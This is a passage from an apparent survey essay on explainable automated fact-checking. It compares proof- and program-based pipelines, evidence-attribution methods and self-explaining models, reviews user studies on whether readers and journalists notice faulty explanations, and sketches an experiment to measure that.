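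The cause is uncertain. Judging by the server's logs, text cached from earlier requests may have played a part, but the researchers didn't test this. When a single loaded copy of the model handled every request in the hard condition, its replies matched those of the first run for 292 of the 293 claims.

If the same claim and passages can produce both "refuted" and "not enough information", the passages alone don't determine the verdict, however well the explanation fits them. A success analysis could therefore rerun each sampled verdict and report the unstable ones separately.

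Removal tests need the same precaution. Even when nothing was removed, about 7% of verdicts changed in the easy condition and 11% in the hard condition. An evaluator who deletes the cited passages and sees 10% of verdicts change might be measuring only this background variation. To find out, they would need a second run on the unaltered evidence.

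## How transparent pipelines and black-box classifiers compare

A transparent pipeline such as acred consists of separate steps whose inputs and outputs people can read. A black-box classifier turns a claim, with or without evidence, into a verdict with no readable steps in between. The common argument that an auditor can see a wrong reason in a pipeline but not in a black box depends on three assumptions that are each only partly true: that the visible steps produced the verdict, that an auditor can recognise a bad step, and that nobody can find out what a black box relied on.

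### ProoFVer: deriving the verdict from a proof

The assumption about the visible steps is safest when the system calculates its verdict from the explanation. Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021), in *ProoFVer*, describe a system of this kind. A language model works through the claim from left to right, matches each phrase with a phrase from the evidence, and labels the pair with one of six operators from natural logic, a form of logic that applies directly to ordinary sentences:

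- **Equivalence:** the phrases mean the same.
- **Forward entailment:** the claim's phrase follows from the evidence.
- **Reverse entailment:** the evidence is too general to establish the claim's phrase.
- **Negation:** one phrase is the opposite of the other.
- **Alternation:** the phrases exclude each other, like "novel" and "short story".
- **Independence:** the phrases are unrelated.

Fixed rules then turn the operators into a verdict. The verdict starts as "supported", and equivalence and forward entailment leave it there. Negation or alternation changes it to "refuted", and a second negation changes it back. Independence changes it to "not enough info", which is final.

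Here is an invented proof for the claim that the director of *Legend* is English:

| Phrase in the claim | Phrase in the evidence | Operator | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director of *Legend* | Brian Helgeland, who directed *Legend* | Equivalence | Supported |
| is English | holds only American citizenship | Alternation | Refuted |

Alternation is correct here because of the word "only". Without it, Helgeland could hold both citizenships. If ProoFVer had matched "is English" with "won an Academy Award" and chosen alternation, the verdict would still be "refuted", but anyone reading the proof could see that the reason was bad.

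On FEVER's test set, ProoFVer was 79.3% accurate, compared with 76.0% for CorefBERT and 74.1% for KGAT, two black-box classifiers that used the same retriever. With a different retriever, it scored 79.5%, barely above a third system's 79.2%. Its advantage was much larger on the symmetric test set, where a model that ignores the evidence gets half the cases right. ProoFVer scored 81.7% and CorefBERT 68.5%, so ProoFVer probably used the evidence better.

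### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Krishna and colleagues call ProoFVer "faithful by construction" because the operators alone determine the verdict. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues had used the phrase in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) for a system in which one model selects a snippet of text and another classifies it without seeing the rest. They count the snippet as a faithful explanation "even if the classifier is arbitrarily complex".

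ProoFVer's rules guarantee that the verdict follows from the proof, but this guarantee doesn't cover how the model chose the operators. The language model reads the whole claim and all the evidence before it writes the proof, so it could guess from the word "English" that the claim is false, then put an alternation wherever one would fit. The rules would still calculate the verdict from the proof, but the proof would only justify a guess the model had already made.

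The way Krishna and colleagues made the training proofs does little to stop the model from reaching the right verdict through wrong steps. They generated the proofs automatically and discarded any sequence of operators that didn't lead to the known correct verdict. This usually left two candidates, and they chose between them using FEVER's records of how annotators had altered each original sentence. The training proofs therefore always reached the right verdict, but nobody had checked every step.

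Some of ProoFVer's proofs are clearly wrong. One claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh. The evidence described it as a single by DJ Fresh, and ProoFVer treated "is mistakenly attributed" as following from "is a single by". It answered "supported", and its operators stayed the same when the researchers removed the word "mistakenly". For the claim that the series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, it produced two negations, which cancelled out.

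*SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), states that ProoFVer ensures that the evidence entails the explanation, within the limits of its logic. The two examples suggest that this is too generous, because ProoFVer's rules ensure that the verdict follows from the operators but not that the operators describe the phrases correctly.

A proof can also omit something that influenced the verdict. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) presents Zero-NatVer, a successor that needs no training proofs. Its language model, Llama3-8B, matches the phrases and writes a comment on each match. The system searches the comments for signals of support or refutation and uses these to narrow the choice of operators, but leaves the comments out of the proof. Without these signals, accuracy on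 the health dataset PubHealth fell from 70.0% to 55.2%.

Strong and colleagues also provide a good test of what proofs cost in accuracy, because they had the same Llama3-8B answer directly:

| Dataset | With a proof | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 51.1% | 58.6% |
| SciFact | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| PubHealth | 70.0% | 78.2% |
| HoVer | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| Average | 59.9% | 62.7% |

The proofs improved performance on HoVer, whose claims combine several facts, but reduced it on real-world claims about health and climate. ProoFVer, trained on FEVER, scored lower than Zero-NatVer on all four datasets, so its success on FEVER didn't carry over well.

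### ProgramFC: deriving the verdict from a program

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, take a different approach with ProgramFC. A language model called Codex, which had seen 20 examples, writes a short program of questions and simpler claims. Another model, FLAN-T5, answers them one at a time, and the last line combines the results. For the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, the program runs like this:

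| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify: James Cameron was born in Canada | True |
| 2 | Question: who directed *Interstellar*? | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify: Christopher Nolan was born in Canada | False |
| 4 | Predict: step 1 and step 3 | False |

If step 2 had returned Hans Zimmer, who composed the film's music and was born in Germany, step 3 and the verdict would still be false. A program that joins its checks with "and" is especially prone to reaching the right verdict despite such an error, because one false result is enough to refute the claim. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe this use of "and" as typical of systems that reason first and give the verdict last.

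Suppose a claim has four parts, one of them false. The system detects the false part 80% of the time and wrongly rejects each true part 10% of the time. If these errors are independent, it will refute the claim 85.4% of the time. In 5.4% of all cases, or about one correct verdict in 16, it misses the false part and rejects only true ones. "Supported" verdicts are less prone to this problem because every check has to succeed.

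Pan and colleagues had annotators inspect 300 wrong verdicts on HoVer, 100 for each level of difficulty. A "hop" is one of the linked facts that a claim requires:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Two-hop | Three-hop | Four-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program | 29 | 38 | 77 |
| Sound program, but a step returned a wrong answer | 71 | 62 | 23 |

Most of the faulty four-hop programs had the wrong structure. One claim was that Emery, a ghost town, is near the city close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city is near Emery, then checked whether that city, rather than Emery, is near the one by the turnpike.

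The annotators didn't inspect any correct verdicts, so nobody knows how many came from faulty programs, but the number could be large. ProgramFC's F1 score on four-hop claims was about 66, which suggests that roughly a third of its verdicts were wrong. If 77% of those wrong verdicts came from faulty programs, faulty programs gave the wrong verdict on about 26 of every 100 claims. If faulty programs reached the right label half the time, they would also have produced about 26 correct verdicts, or two in five of all the correct ones. The one-half rate is only illustrative, and the true rate may be much higher or lower.

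The programs did improve accuracy. When the researchers supplied the evidence, ProgramFC's F1 score on four-hop claims was 66.8, compared with 58.1 for FLAN-T5 without a program and 63.5 for Codex, the best black-box system. On two-hop claims, the classifier DeBERTaV3-NLI scored slightly higher than ProgramFC (77.2 against 75.7). All the systems were limited to 20 training examples from these datasets, so black boxes with full training might have done better. ProgramFC took four to five times as long to run as FLAN-T5 alone.

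These scores come from a version that generates five programs and takes a majority vote. Voting usually raised the scores a little, but it complicates the explanation, because three programs may return "false" for three different reasons while the other two return a different verdict.

Later systems use other structures. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) represents a claim as a graph to help identify the people and things the claim refers to. VeriFin, which Kekatos and colleagues discuss, turns financial claims into formulas, grounds them in company filings and passes them to a mathematical solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92. This is a strong result for a narrow kind of claim, but a system that rejected every claim would get the same result.

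A solver doesn't check whether a formula means the same thing as the claim. If the translation step mistook *Legend* for the 1985 film, the solver could produce a valid proof about its director, Ridley Scott. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than having no certificate, because people are less likely to question it.

### Visible steps, hidden components

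The main objection to pipelines is that black boxes carry out the steps. ProgramFC's trace can show that FLAN-T5 received a question about *Interstellar* and returned "Christopher Nolan", but not whether the model got the name from the evidence or from its training. Pan and colleagues ran ProgramFC without evidence too, and the programs in that setting have the same form. ProvenAI's removal test could show whether the answer depended on a passage.

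An auditor with detailed logs can follow the data through a whole system without learning why the model gave any particular answer. *SCOPE* (2026), for example, describes a system that applies written policies to text by asking a language model many small questions. The system records the exact text and label for every question, but the model runs with its reasoning switched off and returns only the label.

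Such a trace can still show which component failed, as acred's records did. It is faithful to the flow of data between components, but no one should claim more than that unless the components have also been tested.

Auditors may also struggle to find the bad step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 numbered solutions that language models wrote to questions outside fact-checking. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. Pairs of annotators agreed more on whether a solution contained an error (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on which step was wrong (0.43). These agreement figures are rough because they seem to come from just 18 solutions.

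In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 79.6% of the errors in models' written reasoning had no connection to the final answer. Such errors are easier to identify in ProgramFC than in free-form reasoning, because the last line of its program lists the results that determine the verdict. A reader can see whether the result of a faulty step is among them.

Developers currently get little credit for sound reasoning steps. Kekatos and colleagues point out that none of seven standard datasets, including FEVER, HoVer and AVeriTeC, contains reference proofs. A system that derives "refuted" from a valid proof therefore scores the same as one that guesses the label.

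### Scoring each piece of evidence in a black box

An auditor doesn't need readable steps to find out whether a passage influenced a verdict. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, adapted two general methods, LIME and SHAP, to score individual pieces of evidence. Both run the classifier many times on the same claim with different subsets of the evidence. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP estimates how much each piece changes the prediction, averaged over the different combinations it could join. Either way, the result has the form

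prediction ≈ baseline + sum of the contributions of the pieces of evidence

Suppose passage A names Helgeland as the director of *Legend* and passage B gives his citizenship. The table shows invented probabilities of "refuted" for two classifiers and the SHAP scores that follow from them:

| | Uses both passages | Relies on the word "English" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither passage | 50% | 90% |
| A only | 50% | 90% |
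| B only | 50% | 90% |
| Both passages | 90% | 90% |
| Contribution of A | 20 points | 0 |
| Contribution of B | 20 points | 0 |
| Baseline | 50% | 90% |

The two classifiers give the same output when both passages are present, but their scores are completely different. Unlike ProvenAI's removal test, SHAP can handle duplicate evidence. If either passage alone were enough to raise the probability to 90%, SHAP would still give each passage 20 points.

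Bussotti and colleagues studied five verifiers (models that judge a claim against evidence) on four datasets, one of them in two versions. They mixed irrelevant passages into the annotators' evidence and tested whether explanation scores could separate the two. One verifier, GFCE, is based on the joint model from *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* and so selects its own explanatory passages. LIME and SHAP separated the passages better than GFCE's own explanations in 13 of 15 comparisons.

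That doesn't prove that LIME and SHAP were more faithful, because the standard was what annotators considered useful evidence. If a verifier based its verdict on an irrelevant passage, a faithful method would give that passage a high score and be rated lower as a result.

On AVeriTeC, the baseline dominated the predictions of both the GFCE and RoBERTa verifiers, so individual passages explained little. On the two-label version of FEVEROUS, RoBERTa's "refuted" verdicts depended mostly on useful evidence, but its "supported" verdicts didn't. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that the model may answer "supported" whenever it finds nothing that refutes the claim. If so, many of these verdicts could be correct without any supporting evidence.

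The method failed or fell short in several ways:

- The researchers couldn't apply it to GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it would have required hundreds of paid requests per claim. The scores therefore cover only three of the five verifiers.
- For the third language model, Llama 3.1 70B, they used 100 altered inputs per claim instead of 500, and they treat the results as only a rough guide.
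- The scores were better at identifying noise than useful evidence.
- A high baseline can reflect a telltale word, a general preference for one label or remembered facts, and the method doesn't separate these. A claim-only test would help with the first two.
- The scores can depend on which altered inputs the method happens to use, and they may reflect accidental correlations.

For the models they couldn't score, the researchers prompted each model to identify the useful passages. Claude's selections matched the annotators' very closely, but a model can identify good evidence without having used it.

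Even an accurate score doesn't show how a model interpreted a passage. If the passage about Helgeland's Academy Award has a high score, an auditor can suspect a bad inference but can't see what it was. Pipelines and scores therefore work well together. An auditor could use ProgramFC's trace to find a suspicious step, then run SHAP on the evidence for that step alone.

### REFLEX: an explanation with no source to trace

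Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *REFLEX*, take the opposite approach, with a system that writes a verdict and an explanation from the claim alone. They used two datasets of real-world claims, RAW-FC and LIAR-RAW. They first trained Llama-2-7B on explanations written by people, then looked for training claims on which the original and trained models disagreed and one was right. They used the models' internal activations on these claims to derive adjustments that steer the model towards correct verdicts and explanations that agree with those verdicts.

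REFLEX reached an F1 score of 65.0 on RAW-FC, compared with 61.2 for the best rival, which used retrieved evidence. Kong and colleagues argue that retrieved evidence can introduce noise and add delay, but they acknowledge that a model's internal knowledge can become outdated. The RAW-FC claims came from professional fact-checking sites, so the model's original training data may have included some of them or their verdicts.

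They describe the explanations as more faithful, meaning consistent with the verdict and free of contradictions. This consistency means fewer explanations support a different verdict from the one given, but it doesn't show what produced the verdict. ChatGPT rated most of the explanations, and for one type of adjustment its average soundness score was 4.79 whether the verdict was right or wrong, so a convincing explanation evidently didn't indicate a correct verdict.

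An auditor here has no passages to delete, no citations to check and nothing for evidence-level SHAP to score. They could insert words into the claim and see whether the explanation mentions them, but they would have to find sources themselves to check the facts it states.

### What each design reveals, and at what cost

| | ProoFVer | ProgramFC | Black-box classifier with LIME or SHAP | REFLEX, without evidence |
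|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or misread evidence | Visible phrase by phrase | Visible step by step, if the system also stores the passages | Shows which passages mattered, but not how the model read them | Hidden, because it cites no source |
| Sound explanation that did not produce the verdict | Partly ruled out: the operators determine the verdict, but the model may have chosen them to fit | Partly ruled out: the answers determine the verdict, but may come from memory | Low scores for the cited passages are a warning sign | Hidden |
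| Explanation that supports another verdict | Ruled out by the fixed rules | Ruled out for one program, but possible when five vote | No written argument, but scores show passages that push against the verdict | Visible by comparing the two |
| Accuracy | Ahead of rivals on FEVER, but weak on other datasets; Zero-NatVer lost about 3 points on average | Better than the same model without programs, especially on four-hop claims | Unchanged | Ahead of evidence-based rivals on RAW-FC |
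| Labour and computing | Proofs for about 145,000 training claims, mostly generated automatically | 20 example programs, and four to five times the running time | 100 to 500 altered inputs per claim, and 100 annotated claims to set a threshold | Human-written explanations for training, and auditors must find their own evidence |

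## Whether readers and fact-checkers notice a wrong explanation

A readable explanation helps only if someone reads it closely enough to notice when it is wrong. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a survey of open problems in explaining AI systems, describes how people may accept wrong advice because its explanation is persuasive, or reject correct advice because its explanation is inadequate.

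Readers can also accept a system's verdict but reject its explanation. Suppose a system refutes the claim that the director of *Legend* is English on the grounds that the director, Brian Helgeland, has an Academy Award. One reader accepts both the verdict and the argument. Another accepts the verdict but sees that the award proves nothing about nationality, and a third dismisses the whole output. Most user studies measure only whether people reach the right verdict, so they would count the first two readers as equally successful. User accuracy, like system accuracy, therefore doesn't distinguish right verdicts reached for good reasons from those reached for bad ones.

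### Persuasive explanations for wrong verdicts

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool one another. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16 and showed each group different material alongside the claims. When this material included a single explanation, ChatGPT had written it from ten retrieved Wikipedia passages and included a verdict.

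Participants who saw only the claim judged it correctly 59% of the time. Those who read the passages were right 73% of the time and those who read the explanation 74%, but the explanation group took 1.0 minute per claim and the passage group took 2.5. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so participants would probably have done slightly better by copying them than by judging the explanations.

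The results look very different once the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. They agreed with it 65% of the time when it was wrong and 87% of the time when it was right, so they weren't accepting everything. But when participants gave their reasons, they often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

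Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem. Participants in that group evidently spent time on the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim, but their 43% was not significantly better than the 35% for the explanation alone. A link to the evidence may therefore do little to help a reader who has already seen a confident summary of it.

Showing an argument for each side worked better when ChatGPT was wrong, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right, because ChatGPT could often argue convincingly for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. Some participants believed the supporting argument, which only repeated the claim, over the opposing one, which correctly ranked him fifth.

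The figures in the last column are rough because each group had 16 people and each person saw only four or five wrong explanations. The explanations also came from GPT-3.5, which made many more mistakes than current models do. Fewer mistakes would help readers overall, but might make them less inclined to check.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar imbalance in an experiment on AI advice. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they didn't help people override wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper cautions against reading these results as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

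### Lay readers and journalists

Experience seems to help. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Each participant rated the truthfulness of eight news items, then saw an AI system's rating and could revise their own. The system was simulated, and people had prepared its ratings and explanations. Some participants saw only the rating, while others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability score or a short written explanation.

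The simulated system was deliberately wrong about two of the eight items. With its help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while journalists' barely changed, from 88% to 89%. Crowdworkers who saw written explanations did almost as well as journalists, and the difference was not significant. But that comparison included only ten journalists, so it is weak evidence that the two groups were equally good.

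Journalists and crowdworkers both became less accurate on the two mislabelled items after seeing the system's rating, though journalists followed it much less. Schmitt and colleagues chose clearly true or clearly fake stories for these items to make the errors easier to spot, so people may be more easily misled about ordinary claims.

Explanations also increased trust in both groups. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. However, their comparison of mislabelled and correctly labelled items combines all three versions of the system, including the one with no explanation. The comparison therefore shows that wrong ratings misled people, but not how much the explanations contributed.

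### Bad reasons for correct verdicts

Neither experiment was designed to test what happens when the verdict is right and the explanation is wrong. In the study with journalists, every written explanation for a correctly labelled item was meant to be good. Si and colleagues classified ChatGPT's explanations by verdict alone, so the 87% in their table includes an unknown number of cases where people accepted a correct verdict with a faulty argument.

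Si and colleagues looked at why some readers rejected ChatGPT's correct verdicts. Personal knowledge or guessing accounted for 46.4% of these cases, and wrong or poor reasoning in the explanation for 25.0%. The percentages fit a total of 28 cases, so wrong or poor reasoning would account for only seven. They didn't count how many people read equally bad reasoning and accepted it.

Their participants were better at noticing contradictions. In 40.7% of the cases where readers correctly rejected an explanation's wrong verdict, they did so because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. The argument from Helgeland's Academy Award has no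 such contradiction, so a reader would have to notice that a step is missing.

The most direct evidence comes from outside fact-checking. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice for tutors, summarises an earlier experiment in which some AI decisions were correct but had flawed explanations. Most participants tried to make sense of the flawed explanation rather than immediately doubting the decision. They were more likely to question the AI if its visual and written explanations conflicted. If people treat fact-checks the same way, a correct verdict may make a flawed explanation harder to notice.

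Incorrect explanations can also impair people's judgment, even after they stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes two experiments in which people received deliberately incorrect explanations while identifying birds or architectural styles. In both, the explanations made people less accurate while they were using the AI, and in the architecture experiment people also did worse on their own afterwards. Both tasks used images, so the effect on someone reading a political fact-check may be different.

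### What fact-checkers ask for

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for about an hour each. Above all, the interviewees wanted to be able to repeat a check themselves. They asked which sources a tool had searched, what search terms it had used, why it had chosen its evidence, and which part of that evidence led to the verdict. They also preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official data, to the news articles and Wikipedia pages that many automated systems use.

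Some of the fact-checkers' working habits would catch a wrong reason behind a correct verdict. An American journalist would click through to every source to confirm that it matched the tool's account. That would expose a citation to a passage about ticket sales, and she could use the automatic groundedness checks described earlier to decide which statements to look at first. A Polish fact-checker described summarising each article as a list of arguments that must lead to the verdict. If they don't, his team stops to work on the article further. This would expose the Academy Award argument even if every source were genuine.

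Several interviewees found confidence percentages unhelpful. The Polish fact-checker would become more sceptical if a tool gave him only a confidence score of 70%. He would welcome a reason for the doubt, for example that a report's author has often had papers retracted.

The interviewees disagreed about how much faithfulness matters. Three wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if they didn't reflect the tool's inner workings. The American journalist worried that such a tool's account of its method might be made up. The view of the first three is close to how fact-checkers treat their own work. Some admitted that they start from instinct, and their published explanations leave out much of the confusion of the research. They consider this acceptable because a reader can follow the published steps to the same verdict.

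That defence works less well for software. A fact-checker who starts from a hunch can still abandon it when the evidence contradicts it. A model that post-rationalises might give the same verdict whatever evidence it retrieved, and a reader who successfully repeats one of its checks learns only that this verdict was right.

Fact-checkers described their work and what they want in these interviews, which did not measure how many errors they catch. Clicking through to every source also takes up some of the time the tools are meant to save.

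### Approval from 103 journalists

In a larger study, *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025) asked 103 journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience, to rate explanations. Their system splits a claim into ten yes-or-no questions and answers each from web pages. A classifier then calculates the verdict from the number of "yes", "no" and "unverified" answers. A language model writes an article explaining the verdict only after the classifier has produced it, and a further step shortens the article to a summary.

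The journalists rated material for five claims. In 85.7% of ratings, they judged that the automatic summary supported the verdict adequately or better. In 81.2%, they judged it at least as credible and rigorous as a human fact-checker's summary, but they found the two summaries factually aligned in only 67%. If the last two percentages cover the same ratings, then in at least 14% of them a journalist considered the automatic summary at least as credible as the human one without finding that their facts matched. Some of those automatic summaries may have contained different but accurate facts.

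Altoe and colleagues used the study partly to check that their system doesn't invent information, but the study's design can't establish that. They planted no false statements or irrelevant evidence, and they don't report whether participants opened the sources. High ratings could mean that the explanations were sound or that the journalists missed the faults, so the ratings measure approval rather than the ability to detect a wrong reason.

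People who use general chatbots to check facts may have even less information to judge an answer by. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It scored factual accuracy separately from transparency, which includes citing good sources. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. Full Fact also found a few clear cases of inconsistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Someone who asks a question only once can't notice that the answer changes from day to day.

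### The missing experiment

None of these fact-checking studies isolates correct verdicts with wrong explanations. An experiment could do so by keeping the correct verdict fixed and varying only the explanation. For the claim about *Legend*, the versions might be:

| Explanation shown with "refuted" | What a careful reader could notice |
|---|---|
| Helgeland directed the film and holds only American citizenship, with a suitable passage for each fact | Nothing is wrong |
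| The same text, but citing a passage about ticket sales | The passage doesn't support the text |
| Helgeland has an Academy Award, with a passage confirming it | The award is real but doesn't settle his nationality |
| Helgeland directed the film and is English | The explanation contradicts the verdict |

Each participant would see one version per claim, mixed with claims where the verdict is wrong, so that they couldn't assume every verdict was right. They would answer separately whether the claim is true and whether the explanation justifies the verdict, then mark the faulty part. The main result would be

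detection = P(rejects explanation | faulty) − P(rejects explanation | sound)

Subtracting the rejection rate for sound explanations matters because a reader who distrusts every explanation would otherwise get a perfect score instead of zero. If readers rejected 40% of faulty explanations and 25% of sound ones, detection would be 15 percentage points. A study would need about 150 judgements of each kind of explanation to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size, or more if each participant makes several judgements.

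The experimenters could give half the participants access to the cited passages and record who opens them. They could also compare journalists with lay readers. Careful reading can't reveal that a sound explanation played no part in the verdict, so the experimenters could show some participants the result of a removal test and see whether those participants rely on the system less.

A final task would measure what participants learned from the bad explanation. Those who read the Academy Award argument would be given a passage stating that Danny Boyle won an Academy Award for *Slumdog Millionaire*, then judge whether the film's director is English. If they rejected this true claim more often than participants who read the sound explanation, the faulty reason would have caused an error even though the original verdict was correct.
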